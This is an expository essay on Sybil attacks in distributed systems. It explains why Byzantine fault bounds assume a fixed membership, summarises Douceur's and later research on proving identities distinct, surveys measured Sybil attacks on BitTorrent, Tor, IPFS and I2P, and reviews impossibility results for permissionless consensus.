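# Sybil attacks and the failure of fixed-membership fault bounds in open networks

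## What does a fault bound assume about who takes part?

In a Sybil attack, one participant joins a computer network under many names and so gains the influence of many participants. The term comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the term, and Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced it to computer science.

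Sybil attacks matter because many distributed systems, from replicated databases to blockchains, come with a guarantee such as "this works as long as fewer than a third of the members misbehave". That fraction is the fault bound, the largest share of faulty participants under which a protocol's guarantees still hold. The classic proofs of such guarantees apply to a closed group, whose members somebody listed before the system started. On an open network, anyone can become a member by making up a name, so we can infer very little about the number of bad actors from a bound on the share of bad names.

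### The agreement problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is about how computers connected only by messages can agree on a value when some of them are faulty. It starts from the practice of making a system reliable by running the same computation on several processors and taking a majority vote on the results. The vote helps only if all the working processors begin with the same input, and a broken sensor can give different readings to different processors.

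"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes faulty computers as traitors in an army. A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat", and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. A traitor may do anything, including telling different people different things. Computer scientists call this arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, a term that covers coordinated lying as well as ordinary malfunction.

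*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors can't tolerate a fault in one of them, at least with ordinary unsigned messages. Until then, people had generally assumed they could. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander told them different things, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He must obey the commander in case the commander is loyal, and Lieutenant 2 must do the same for the same reason. A disloyal commander who gives them different orders can therefore make one attack and the other retreat.

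The impossibility result for three generals, one of them a traitor, extends to larger numbers by simulation. If a method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it by each playing m imaginary generals. One traitor among the three would play at most m traitorous parts, so the method would work, and the three would have solved a problem that has no solution. Therefore, m traitors require at least 3m + 1 generals. The proof lets a single participant play a third of the roles, which is more or less a Sybil attack, although that name came two decades later.

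### Slow messages and silent members

The number of faults a protocol can tolerate also depends on the network. In a synchronous network, messages always arrive within a known delay, so a member who hears nothing in time can conclude that the sender is faulty. An asynchronous network has no such limit, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in it if even one member may crash. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced a middle case, partial synchrony, that suits the internet better. In the version relevant here, messages may be late or lost until some unknown moment, after which they arrive within a known delay.

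With f as the number of Byzantine members, the smallest memberships that allow agreement are these:

| Network | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 3f + 1 | no fixed ratio: any number of faults |
| Partially synchronous | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

The arithmetic further down addresses the top right cell, which appears to avoid the problem entirely. On a network with unpredictable delays, however, no cryptography can raise the fault bound above one third.

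### Why one third: overlapping quorums

A quorum is a set of participants large enough that its agreement settles a decision. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov derive the fault bound from how quorums overlap.

A system has n members, of whom up to f may be faulty. No member can wait for more than n − f replies, because the f faulty members may never answer. But the f members who stayed silent might be honest and merely slow, in which case f of those who answered might be lying. Any two decisions based on n − f replies each have at least n − 2f repliers in common. Up to f of these may be lying, which leaves at least n − 3f honest ones. The second decision can reflect the first only if n − 3f is at least one, so n must exceed 3f.

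At the minimum, n = 3f + 1, a quorum has 2f + 1 members, and any two quorums share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members. At most f of those are faulty, so at least one is correct. One is enough. In Castro and Liskov's algorithm every client request gets a sequence number, and a correct member never backs two different requests for the same number in the same round. If two requests both collected a quorum for one number, some correct member would have backed both, which its program forbids. With four members and one fault, quorums have three members and overlap in two. The 2f + 1 correct members also form a quorum by themselves, so the faulty ones can't halt the system by keeping quiet.

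### What the argument takes for granted

The argument needs a known number of members, n. Castro and Liskov's algorithm numbers the members from 0 to n − 1 and picks the leader of each round by dividing the round number by n and taking the remainder. In the earlier version of the system, described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), every member also holds the public keys of all the others. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) calls this the permissioned setting, where designers fix the list of members in advance, with one identity each. It notes that many protocols are not well defined outside this setting. For example, a rule that waits for two thirds of the members has no meaning if the number of members is unknown.

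A fault bound also needs each name on the list to stand for a different participant. In Douceur's terms, an identity is a name or public key under which something takes part in a protocol, and an entity is one independently controlled participant, however many identities it uses. The quorum argument counts identities to draw a conclusion about entities, which is valid as long as the two match one to one. In 1982, ensuring this match took almost no extra work. Lamport and colleagues required that the receiver of a message know who sent it, and for unsigned messages they proposed to ensure this with fixed lines between processors. A fixed line is good evidence that a participant is distinct, since somebody had to put a machine at the other end.

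Finally, Castro and Liskov openly assume f, the limit on faults; nothing in the algorithm enforces it. The limit is believable if members fail independently. In 1999 they wrote that, for failures to be independent under attack, each machine should run different software and have a different root password and a different administrator. In 2002 they warned that if failures are strongly correlated, exceeding the limit is hardly less likely than a single fault, and replication helps little.

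Their later system relaxes the assumption in one respect. It periodically restores every member, even those nobody suspects, so it survives any number of faults over its lifetime provided fewer than a third of the members fail within one short window, perhaps a few minutes. This helps against an intruder who breaks into listed machines one after another, but not against an attacker who adds machines to the list, because a machine that was hostile when it joined has no earlier correct state to restore.

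### Fifty keys

Suppose h honest members hold one identity each, and one attacker adds s identities. The attacker's share is s / (h + s). It reaches one third when 3s = h + s, that is, when s = h/2.

Against 100 honest members, the attacker needs 50 keys to break the condition n > 3f. With 49 keys the condition still holds, since 149 is more than 147, but with 50 both sides equal 150. If a quorum is 100 of the 150 identities, the attacker can split the honest members into two halves and give both halves its 50 votes. Each half then counts 100 votes and finalises a different decision. A quorum of 101 prevents this split, but the attacker can then stop voting, which leaves only the 100 honest votes, too few to decide anything.

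Keeping the quorum fixed when the attacker joins makes things worse. The right quorum for 100 members is 67. If those 100 honest members split evenly, an attacker with 17 keys can vote with both sides and bring each to 67. An attacker with 67 keys can reach the quorum alone.

Raising the threshold would do little to stop the attacker. If a protocol tolerated any share of faulty identities below φ, an attacker facing h honest members would need φh / (1 − φ) keys. Against the same 100 members, that is 100 keys for a threshold of one half, 900 for nine tenths, and 9,900 for ninety-nine hundredths. A computer can generate key pairs by itself, and a laptop can produce 9,900 of them in minutes. Recruiting more honest members would not help much either. At a threshold of one third, doubling them to 200 raises the number of keys the attacker needs from 50 to 100, so one more key offsets two new members,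 each with a machine and someone to maintain it.

In a synchronous network with signatures, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm copes with any number of traitors, but the designers must choose that number, m, beforehand because it determines how many signatures an order must collect before the generals stop relaying it. A decision can take m + 1 successive relays, and no solution that copes with m traitors can guarantee fewer. Designers who prepare for 9,900 false identities must therefore allow for 9,901 relays, and the attacker can always exceed the limit by making more keys. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a sensible outcome. When the generals pool their opinions and follow the majority, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. But an attacker with 101 identities can outvote 100 honest members even when they are unanimous, and they will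 then all agree on the attacker's choice.

Douceur states that if each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only about φ/g of faulty entities. With φ at one third and g at 50, the tolerated share is below one percent. In the example, one attacker among 101 entities was enough to defeat the fault bound.

### What a signature proves

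Signatures don't establish how many people hold the keys, even if every member signs its messages and nobody can forge a signature. The verifier takes a message, a signature and a public key, and learns whether someone holding the matching private key signed that message. Two messages that pass under the same key come from the same holder or from people who share the key. If they pass under different keys, the verifier can't tell whether there are two holders, because one person with two keys can produce exactly what two people with one key each would produce.

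Signatures thus establish that today's correspondent is the same as yesterday's (persistence), but not that two correspondents are different entities (distinctness). Douceur noted in 2002 that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with persistence and unforgeability, not distinctness. Bazzi and Konjevod likewise observe in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* that standard authentication prevents impersonation of existing identities but does nothing to stop the proliferation of pseudonyms.

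Signatures help in the synchronous case when participants already know one another's public keys. In the three generals example, if the commander has to sign his orders, Lieutenant 2 can show Lieutenant 1 the signed "retreat", and both can see that the commander issued two orders, because both know which key is his. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden report a result by Borcherding, who kept the number of participants fixed and gave them a signature scheme, but let each start without knowing the others' public keys. Agreement then becomes impossible once a third of the participants may be Byzantine, the same bound as without signatures, even though the network is synchronous and nobody holds a second identity. I think this means that much of the power of signatures came from the list of keys that the members shared beforehand, which an open network doesn't have. Whether strangers can prove they are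 distinct by some other means is a separate question, and Douceur's answer was very nearly no.

### Identities, entities, principals and instances

Two more terms are needed when the participants are AI agents. A principal is the person or organisation that one or more agents act for. An instance is one running copy of an agent.

Suppose a firm, the principal, uses an AI agent to buy supplies on an online marketplace. It starts forty copies of the agent, called instances, and each instance opens two accounts, for a total of eighty identities. As long as the firm can direct all the instances, the marketplace is dealing with one entity. A Sybil identity is any extra identity held by an entity that already has one, so this entity holds seventy-nine. The term doesn't imply bad intent, since the firm may have wanted separate accounts for its bookkeeping. The harm begins when somebody counts the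 accounts as independent participants.

Entities are counted by who controls them, so their number can change while the other three counts stay the same. If an intruder takes over ten of the forty copies, there are still eighty accounts, forty instances and one principal, but there are now two entities, and only one of them does what the firm wants.

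## Can strangers on a network prove that they are distinct?

Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority to vouch for them, strangers can prove they are distinct only under conditions that no large network meets. His argument has a simple model of a network and four lemmas, each proved in a few lines.

### A forgiving network

Douceur's model has no central authority. Every entity is connected to a "cloud" that broadcasts each message to all the others. Correct entities follow the protocol and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources allow, including presenting extra identities. All entities have enough computing power to use public-key cryptography, but not enough to break it.

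Unlike on the internet, every message on this network arrives within a known time, so faulty entities can't cut anyone off. Douceur chose an easy setting deliberately, because if strangers can't prove they are distinct there, they are even less likely to manage it on a worse network. He left out one convenience, the fixed lines in the Byzantine generals paper, because whoever installed them would already have acted as a central authority.

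An entity can test directly whether a newcomer is genuine, or it can rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the newcomer. Douceur proves two lemmas about each method.

### Testing newcomers

Two strangers can convince a third party that they are distinct only by doing something that one entity couldn't do alone, so a test has to use up something scarce. But the test can't require more than the weakest honest member has, or it would shut that member out. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can therefore pass ρ tests at once and present ρ identities (Lemma 1). If the network admits old phones and the attacker owns a server a hundred times as powerful, the attacker gets a hundred identities, which is enough to break a one-third fault bound in a network with 200 honest members.

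Douceur describes three kinds of challenge that would, at least in theory, prevent an attacker from achieving more than that minimum. In a communication challenge, the tester broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only replies that arrive within a short interval, which limits how many a single connection can send. In a storage challenge, the tester sends each identity a large, unique block of data that can't be compressed, then asks for small excerpts to check that all the identities are storing their blocks at the same time.

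In a computation challenge, the tester sends a random number, and the newcomer has to find text to put around it so that a hash function gives an output ending in a set number of zero bits. A hash function scrambles any input into random-looking bits, so the only way to solve the puzzle is by trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer always takes a single calculation.

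Lemma 2 shows that if the tester examines newcomers one after another, an attacker can pass under one name, free its machine and pass again under the next, as many times as it likes. All the tests therefore have to happen at once. An open network gains members continually, so it would have to retest everybody whenever somebody joined.

Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts and drop any identity that fails to produce them. An attacker who has reused the same disk space for several identities eventually gets caught. However, the test works only if it fills most of a member's disk, which leaves little room for useful data. Douceur suggests filling the disk with data that the network wants to store anyway, encrypted differently for each member. He considers Lemma 2 insurmountable for computing speed and bandwidth, because a machine can devote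 them to one identity now and to another a minute later.

### Letting members vouch for newcomers

A network could spread the work by accepting any newcomer vouched for by at least q existing members. By Lemma 3, q faulty entities are enough to defeat this rule. Each gets in under one identity, and together they vouch for any number of invented ones.

Fewer than q attackers can succeed if their machines are more powerful. A set of |F| faulty entities needs combined resources that match those of q + |F| of the weakest machines. The extra |F| is included because each attacker may have some leftover capacity that is too small to support another identity. If q is 50, ten attackers with the resources of sixty weak machines can present at least 50 identities, which can then vouch for any others the attackers create.

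Lemma 4 shows that if the |C| correct entities don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even one attacker with the weakest possible machine can obtain |C|/q identities, rounded down. The attacker divides the correct entities into groups of at least q and approaches each group in turn under a different name, reusing its one machine for every test. Each group then vouches for a different identity.

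With 1,000 correct entities and 50 vouchers required per identity, each attacker can present 20 identities. Douceur's rule divides the tolerated share by 20, so a tolerance of one third of identities becomes one sixtieth of entities. This is slightly pessimistic because one sixtieth is the ratio of attackers to identities, not to entities. Twenty-five attackers would hold 500 of 1,500 identities, reaching the one-third limit, but would make up about one in 41 of the entities.

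In another respect, the figure is far too optimistic, because Douceur treats the two vouching lemmas separately and attackers can combine them. In this example, three weak attackers among 1,003 entities can each get 20 identities accepted. Together they have 60, more than the 50 they need to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Requiring 501 vouchers would limit a weak attacker to one identity, but every honest newcomer would have to satisfy more than half the network.

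The remedy for the problem in Lemma 4 is for all members to test newcomers at the same time, so an honest newcomer must answer 1,000 challenges at once. This is easy for communication tests in Douceur's model, since everyone hears the same broadcast reply. It is probably impossible for storage tests, because each tester's data takes up space that the newcomer can't offer to another tester. Puzzles can work if the newcomer strings together the random numbers from all the testers and solves one puzzle that contains them all. If an attacker submits one combined solution under several names, a tester can catch this by checking whether two newcomers sent the same string.

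Without an authority, a network needs members with nearly equal resources who all test every newcomer at the same time, and it must admit a newcomer only if more members vouch for it than are faulty. Douceur argues that a large network cannot assume or create these conditions. I find this convincing as long as the aim is to count entities. A network could instead give influence in proportion to resources, as Bitcoin later did with computing power, so that an attacker would gain nothing by splitting one machine's power among many identities.

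### Authorities in disguise

Douceur found that some systems of the time that seemed to manage without an authority depended on one indirectly. The cooperative storage system CFS identified each machine partly by its IP address, so it depended on ICANN, which oversees address allocation. The file system SFS used domain names, which also come from a central registry. The hardware platform EMBASSY tied machines to cryptographic keys built into the device, so it relied on its maker, Wave Systems.

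These arrangements may well stop Sybil attacks, but someone could change the underlying system for unrelated reasons and remove the protection without noticing. Douceur's example was a privacy feature proposed for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. The feature would have undone much of the central allocation that CFS assumed. Bazzi and Konjevod add that attackers can fake IP addresses and that internet providers often change a customer's address from one day to the next.

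### What distance can establish

Douceur's lemmas apply to entities that know nothing about one another except what they can learn from messages and tests of resources. Bazzi and Konjevod add the assumptions that every machine has a physical location and that messages take longer to travel farther. A machine can appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't appear closer. It can't reply before a probe arrives, because the reply must repeat a random string from the probe.

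Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are 100 milliseconds apart in round-trip time. The only attacker on the network is 30 milliseconds from A, so it must be at least 70 milliseconds from B. None of its identities can reply to B within 50 milliseconds, however much computing power it has. If someone stores a file with ten identities within 50 milliseconds of A and ten within 50 milliseconds of B, at least ten separate machines hold a copy, though nobody can tell which ten.

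This achieves less than Douceur asked for. He wanted to know whether any two identities were distinct, whereas Bazzi and Konjevod look for a lower limit on the number of entities behind a group of identities. That limit is enough for storing spare copies of a file.

Additional reference machines, called beacons, also make it possible to tell some individual identities apart. If three beacons form a triangle, a lone attacker faking a position inside it would have to be at least as close to every beacon as the false position is. No other point meets this condition, because moving away from a point inside a triangle always increases the distance to at least one corner.

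Colluding attackers can do better if they can answer each beacon separately. Three of them, one beside each beacon, can then pass for a single machine anywhere in the triangle. Bazzi and Konjevod show that k colluders can simulate at most k² positions if the beacons can limit the range of their broadcasts and the applicants can't detect that range. This limits the attack, but ten machines could still pass for up to a hundred.

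The method also requires machines that don't move, network delays that accurately reflect distance, enough honest beacons, and applicants who already know the beacons' public keys. Bazzi and Konjevod argue that the beacons aren't a central authority, since they learn about applicants only through remote measurements. Still, starting with known beacons reintroduces a small part of the fixed membership list. The test distinguishes only locations, so someone who rents servers in twenty cities can pass as twenty participants.

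### Counting false identities in BitTorrent

Theory doesn't settle whether anyone actually carries out Sybil attacks. In *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, Wang and Kangasharju (2012) looked for them in one of the indexes through which BitTorrent users find one another. The index is a distributed hash table, a directory that its members store jointly. Each member and each file is identified by a long number, and members keep the entries for files whose numbers are close to their own. Members could choose their own numbers.

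Wang and Kangasharju had sampled a random part of the network every 30 minutes since December 2010 and noticed odd behaviour. To investigate, they searched for random identifiers that almost certainly belonged to nobody and noted who claimed to own them. They also set traps by requesting non-existent files with identifiers close to their own machine's. Ordinary members had no reason to follow up on these requests, so anyone who came looking for the files had been eavesdropping.

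By one estimate, the network contained about 300,000 Sybil identities, and the number was growing. One operator, using a few machines rented from Amazon, accounted for 56 percent of the Sybil identities seen in 2011, running between 80,000 and 290,000 of them over the year. It seemed to be monitoring which files people published. Another 27 percent came from addresses belonging to a large international internet provider.

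The provider may have had an innocent motive, since it was apparently trying to keep traffic within its own network. Wang and Kangasharju asked its Sybil identities for download partners for eight files, once from inside the provider's network and once from outside. For the six popular files, the inside client received a much higher share of partners who were also the provider's customers than the outside client did, over 90 percent at the peak.

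Wang and Kangasharju saw no overt malice from either operator, though both could record what many people were downloading and could have hijacked large parts of the index. The false identities probably also distorted research. A study that measured how long members stay online by checking whether they reply would have counted one operator's false identities as many separate users who stayed online for a long time.

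### Sybil relays in Tor

Tor hides who is communicating with whom by passing encrypted traffic through several relays run by volunteers. Someone who controls both the first and last relay on a path can compare the timing of the traffic and link a user to a destination. Running a relay takes bandwidth and processing power, and a hundred relays take about a hundred times as much as one. Nine directory servers also act as something close to a central authority. They vote every hour on the list of relays, and five of them can remove a relay. They accept at most two relays per IP address.

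In *Identifying and Characterizing Sybils in the Tor Network* (2016), Winter, Ensafi and colleagues searched the archive of these hourly lists from 2007 to the start of 2016. They looked for relays that joined or left together, went online and offline at the same times, changed their keys unusually often, or had very similar settings. Separately, they sent decoy traffic through the network for 18 months and found 251 final relays that tampered with it.

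They describe twenty of the groups they uncovered. The largest appeared in December 2014, when somebody started 4,615 relays on Google's cloud service, apparently as a prank. If these relays had lasted long enough to qualify, they would have made up almost half the directories through which users find Tor's hidden services, websites whose location Tor conceals. The directory servers began rejecting them after ten hours. Researchers ran several of the other groups, including one with 1,424 identities on 88 IP addresses.

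A group's size was a poor guide to the harm it did. Four groups of between 8 and 71 relays diverted Bitcoin payments by replacing the addresses of hidden websites with those of imitations. The search of the archive missed six of the seven groups that tampered with traffic, and only the decoys exposed those six. Winter and colleagues note that their results are a lower bound, because operators can escape notice by starting their relays at different times and varying the settings.

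A more serious attack took place in 2014. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014), an announcement on the Tor Project's blog, reports that about 115 relays joined on 30 January and stayed until 4 July, although Winter and colleagues date their removal to 8 July. The relays' operators tried to identify people who looked up or ran hidden services. The relays supplied about 6.4 percent of the capacity of Tor's entry guards, the relays that users connect to first. Winter and colleagues report that the operators were supposedly researchers affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University.

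The Tor Project's monitoring had flagged the relays when they joined, but the developers decided that they were too small a share of the network to worry about. Their share was also below a fault bound of one third, but that bound doesn't measure the risk to an individual user. Each user's software kept three entry guards at the time. If it picked them independently and in proportion to capacity, the chance that at least one belonged to the attacker was 1 − 0.936³, or about 18 percent. Users also replaced their guards periodically, so the risk grew over the five months.

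### IPFS: 45 identities among 25,000

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) stores files on its participants' machines and finds them through a distributed hash table like BitTorrent's. In *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023) tested how easily an attacker could make a chosen file impossible to find. They ran the experiment on the live network, which had about 25,000 machines online. They used only random files they had published themselves, and informed the company that maintains IPFS.

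Sridhar and colleagues found that 45 Sybil identities, less than 0.2 percent of the network, blocked a file with 99 percent success, and that an attack could cost as little as $4. IPFS keeps the record of a file's location on only the 20 machines whose identifiers are closest to the file's own, and an attacker can generate identifiers until enough of them are close to it. If the identifiers were random, 45 newcomers would rarely have taken even one of the 20 places. A network-wide fault bound therefore gives no protection to a file that depends on 20 members the attacker can replace. Sridhar and colleagues point out that making identities harder to create, for instance by requiring puzzles, would hardly help either, because the attacker needs so few.

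Their defence relies on an attacker being able to add identities but not remove honest ones. A machine first checks whether the identifiers around a file are closer together than chance would suggest. If so, it sends the file's record to every machine in a region wide enough to contain about 20 honest ones, however many false ones it also contains. The method needs an estimate of the network's size, which a machine gets from the spacing of identifiers around random points. To distort this estimate much, an attacker would need roughly as many Sybil identities as the network has members. In live tests, the check caught 99 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm in 4 percent of cases without an attack.

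Wang and Kangasharju had warned in 2012 that attackers could run the same sort of statistical check themselves and stay just below the alarm threshold. In *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025), de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat spaced their Sybil identities to avoid detection in this way and had them return false records instead of none. About 80 percent of attempts to find the target file failed, even with the newest known defence in place. The researchers propose dropping the alarm and always sending records to the wider region, which they say stops both kinds of attack when combined with searches along separate paths.

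*Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025), published a few months later, mentions several Sybil attacks on IPFS and describes them as since mitigated. Given the 80 percent failure rate, I take this to mean that developers have countered those particular attacks, not that IPFS is now safe from Sybil attacks in general.

### An accidental attack on I2P

In February 2026, the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf disrupted I2P, an anonymity network similar to Tor, apparently by accident. A botnet is a group of infected devices that criminals control remotely, and Kimwolf consisted mostly of household devices such as TV streaming boxes and routers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the operators wanted a backup channel for sending commands to their devices and admitted trying to connect 700,000 of them to I2P. The network's founder said I2P normally has 15,000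 to 20,000 devices on any given day.

If all 700,000 had joined, they would have made up more than 97 percent of the network. It is unclear how many did. In *Users Reporting Network Under Attack*, a post on an I2P forum, Chef K quotes developers who had noticed 15,000 new routers by 3 February. Users later reported tens of thousands. Many people could no longer connect, and about a week later I2P was still running at roughly half its normal capacity.

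A botnet would also pass most of the tests that Douceur, Bazzi and Konjevod considered. Each infected device has its own processor, storage, internet connection and location, and usually its own IP address. It can solve its own puzzle, store its own block of data and answer a beacon from where it really is, at the same time as the others. None of these tests detects that the same people control the devices, which is the only thing that makes them a single entity.

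## What can be agreed when nobody knows who is taking part?

Strangers on a large network can't establish how many entities they are dealing with, but they may still agree on something. A rough idea of who is present, or a limit on something other than the number of attackers, might be enough. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden worked out what remains possible as a protocol has less and less information about its participants.

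### Three separate difficulties

An open network differs from a closed group in three ways. Nobody knows beforehand which entities will take part, or how many. Entities can become inactive and return whenever they like. Each entity can also use any number of Sybil identities. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden treat these as independent difficulties, because a network can have any one without the others.

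Solving one of these problems therefore does not solve the others. If every person had exactly one key and could never get another, Sybil identities would be impossible. The right quorum size would still be uncertain, because nobody would know which keyholders had joined or which of those had gone offline.

Researchers had already studied two of these difficulties without Sybil identities. In work on consensus with unknown participants, which began before Bitcoin, each member has a single identity and stays active. Each member knows only some of the others at first and discovers more later, but everyone knows a limit on the number of faulty members.

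Khanchandani and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures*, showed that members of a synchronous network can agree without knowing how many members there are or how many are faulty, as long as fewer than a third are faulty. This is the same bound as for a fixed list without signatures. In a synchronous network, every honest member's broadcast arrives within a known time, so a member can wait that long, count the identities it has heard from and work with fractions of that count. A faulty member can distort the counts by contacting only some members, but it has only one identity, so it can change each count by at most one.

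Pass and Shi (2017) studied inactive members in what they called the sleepy model. *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (2025) describes the model as a synchronous network with a fixed list of members who have known public keys, any of whom may be asleep. Even if everyone is honest, Castro and Liskov's algorithm stops when 40 of 100 members are asleep, because it needs 67 votes. Pass and Shi's protocol continues as long as the honest members who are awake outnumber the faulty ones.

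The drawback is that the fault bound now applies to the members who are awake, not to the whole list. If only 20 honest members out of 1,000 are awake, 20 attackers are enough to break it, although they are 2 percent of the list.

Unknown and inactive members cause much the same problems, because a member who never wakes up is in effect not a member. "Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus" treats unknown participation as the special case of the sleepy model in which the same members stay awake throughout.

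### Four settings

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden arrange protocols by how much information they have about who is currently taking part.

In the fully permissionless setting, they have none. Bitcoin works this way, since people can switch their machines on or off without telling anyone.

In the dynamically available setting, only identities on a changing list can take part. The list might consist of the keys that have locked up money as a deposit, known as stake. Many of the listed identities may be offline, but if honest entities hold any stake, at least one of them is active. The standard example is Ouroboros, the protocol behind the cryptocurrency Cardano.

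The quasi-permissionless setting also has a changing list of identities, but every honest identity on it is active. Algorand, another cryptocurrency, relies on this. The permissioned setting has a closed group in which every honest member is active. Tendermint, a protocol that leaves the choice of members to some outside process, is an example of the permissioned setting.

The table shows how large a faulty share each setting can tolerate, assuming participants can sign messages. In the permissioned setting, this is a share of the members. In the other three, it is a share of a scarce resource, such as computing power or stake, that determines each participant's influence.

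| Setting | Example | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Bitcoin | under 1/2, with a small chance of error | impossible even with no faults |
| Dynamically available | Ouroboros | under 1/2, with a small chance of error | impossible even with no faults |
| Quasi-permissionless | Algorand | under 1/2 | under 1/3 |
| Permissioned | Tendermint | under 1/2 | under 1/3 |

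Lamport and colleagues' "The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that generals can tolerate any number of traitors if they have signatures and a synchronous network, but their task is to pass on one commander's order. Here, every participant starts with its own value, 0 or 1, and if they all start with the same value, they must agree on it.

This requirement explains the limit of one half. Suppose half the participants start with 0 and half with 1, everyone is honest, and the protocol settles on 0. Now suppose everyone starts with 1, but the half that previously started with 0 is faulty and behaves as before. The honest half receives the same messages, so it settles on 0, which is wrong. Signatures don't help because nobody has forged anything. *Consensus in the Unknown-Participation Message-Adversary Model* (2023) adds that if at least half the participants are faulty, an outside observer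 can't tell what the others decided.

### Why influence has to depend on a resource

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that, without a limit on resources, no protocol can guarantee agreement in the fully permissionless setting, however small the faulty share of entities (Proposition 3.1). This holds even when the network is synchronous, everyone is always active, and everyone knows which entities exist but not which identities belong to each.

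In each of three hypothetical situations, 100 entities, one of them an attacker, have 198 identities between them. Half of the identities behave like honest participants who started with 0, and the other half like honest participants who started with 1.

1. The attacker has invented all 99 identities that favour 1. The 99 honest entities all started with 0, so they must settle on 0.
2. The attacker has invented 98 of the identities that favour 0, and one that favours 1. Of the honest entities, 98 started with 1, and only Alice started with 0. Alice sees exactly what she would see in situation 1, so she settles on 0, and the others have to agree with her.
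3. Everything looks the same as in situation 2, but Alice is a second attacker. She started with 1 and is pretending to have started with 0. All the honest entities started with 1, so they must settle on 1. However, they see exactly what they saw in situation 2, where they settled on 0.

No protocol can satisfy all three requirements, even though only two of the 100 entities are attackers. The same argument works with two attackers among a million entities.

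This proof depends on Sybil identities, because a single attacker must pose as 99 participants without using extra resources. If each entity had one identity, Khanchandani and Wattenhofer's protocol would solve the problem. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conclude that a usable limit must apply to a resource that an attacker needs more of to imitate more participants. Their other impossibility results assume such a limit, and none of them depends on Sybil identities.

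### A decision that may never come

If attackers have limited resources, a synchronous network can reach agreement, but not with certainty. In the fully permissionless setting, every deterministic protocol, one that makes no random choices, can run forever without reaching a decision (Theorem 6.1). This is true even if the faulty entities hold a tiny share of the resource and only crash or send messages late. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden published a first version of this result in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021).

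In a closed group with at most m faulty members, m + 1 relays are enough because the attackers eventually run out of members who can cause a new delay. In an open network, new attackers can keep arriving. Suppose 100 new entities arrive at every step with equal shares of the resource, send one message each and leave. If one in each batch is faulty, the faulty share stays at 1 percent, but every step brings a new faulty entity that can cause another delay.

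The proof shows that the outcome can stay open indefinitely. It begins by finding a starting point from which the protocol could end in either 0 or 1. The entities can be sorted into 100 groups so that each batch has one member from every group. A sequence of starting points then runs from one where all the groups have 0 to one where all have 1, changing one group at a time. The protocol must end in 0 from the first starting point and in 1 from the last.

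At least one starting point leaves the outcome open. Otherwise, two neighbouring starting points in the line would lead to different outcomes, even though they differ only in the values held by one group. All members of that group could crash before sending anything, since this adds only one faulty entity to each batch. Everyone else would then see the same thing in both cases, so they couldn't reach different outcomes.

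An open outcome can always stay open for another step. Suppose it couldn't, and that the outcome will be 1 if all messages arrive promptly and 0 if a faulty entity's message is late. If the late message instead reaches one recipient on time, then two, and so on until everyone has it, at some point a single recipient changes the outcome from 0 to 1. But that recipient could be the faulty entity in its own batch and crash before telling anyone whether the message arrived. The others couldn't tell the two cases apart, so the outcome can't depend on whether that recipient got the message on time.

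The theorem would hold even if every entity had exactly one identity. It relies on an unlimited number of entities and on the active ones changing completely from one step to the next. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden leave open whether knowing a maximum number of entities would be enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

The theorem has limited practical effect because it shows that an endless run is possible, not that it is likely. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos proved that Bitcoin's method can make the chance of error as small as desired if attackers have less than half the computing power and blocks are far enough apart. Their result doesn't require signatures, whereas a closed group without signatures can tolerate faults in only fewer than a third of its members. Computing power partly replaces signatures because it also limits how many honest participants an attacker can imitate.

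A list of stakeholders helps too, because participants can ignore every identity that had no stake at the start, which limits the number of faulty ones. Losa and Gafni found a deterministic protocol for the dynamically available setting that always finishes, provided that faulty entities hold less than half the active stake and only crash or delay messages. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conjecture that the same is possible when faulty entities behave arbitrarily, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

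### When silence has two explanations

Agreement is impossible in the dynamically available setting when network delays are unpredictable, even if everyone is honest (Theorem 7.2). It is also impossible in the harder, fully permissionless setting.

Suppose 50 participants are in Europe and 50 in America. The Europeans all start with 0 and the Americans with 1. If one side is asleep, the other has to decide by itself and settles on the value it started with. Suppose instead that everybody is awake, but the network holds up all messages across the Atlantic until both sides have decided. Each side sees exactly what it would see if the other were asleep, so the Europeans settle on 0 and the Americans on 1.

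Random choices don't solve the problem. If a protocol fails with probability at most ε, each side makes its expected choice with probability at least 1 − ε, so the two sides disagree with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Disagreement is a failure, so 1 − 2ε can't exceed ε, and ε must be at least one third.

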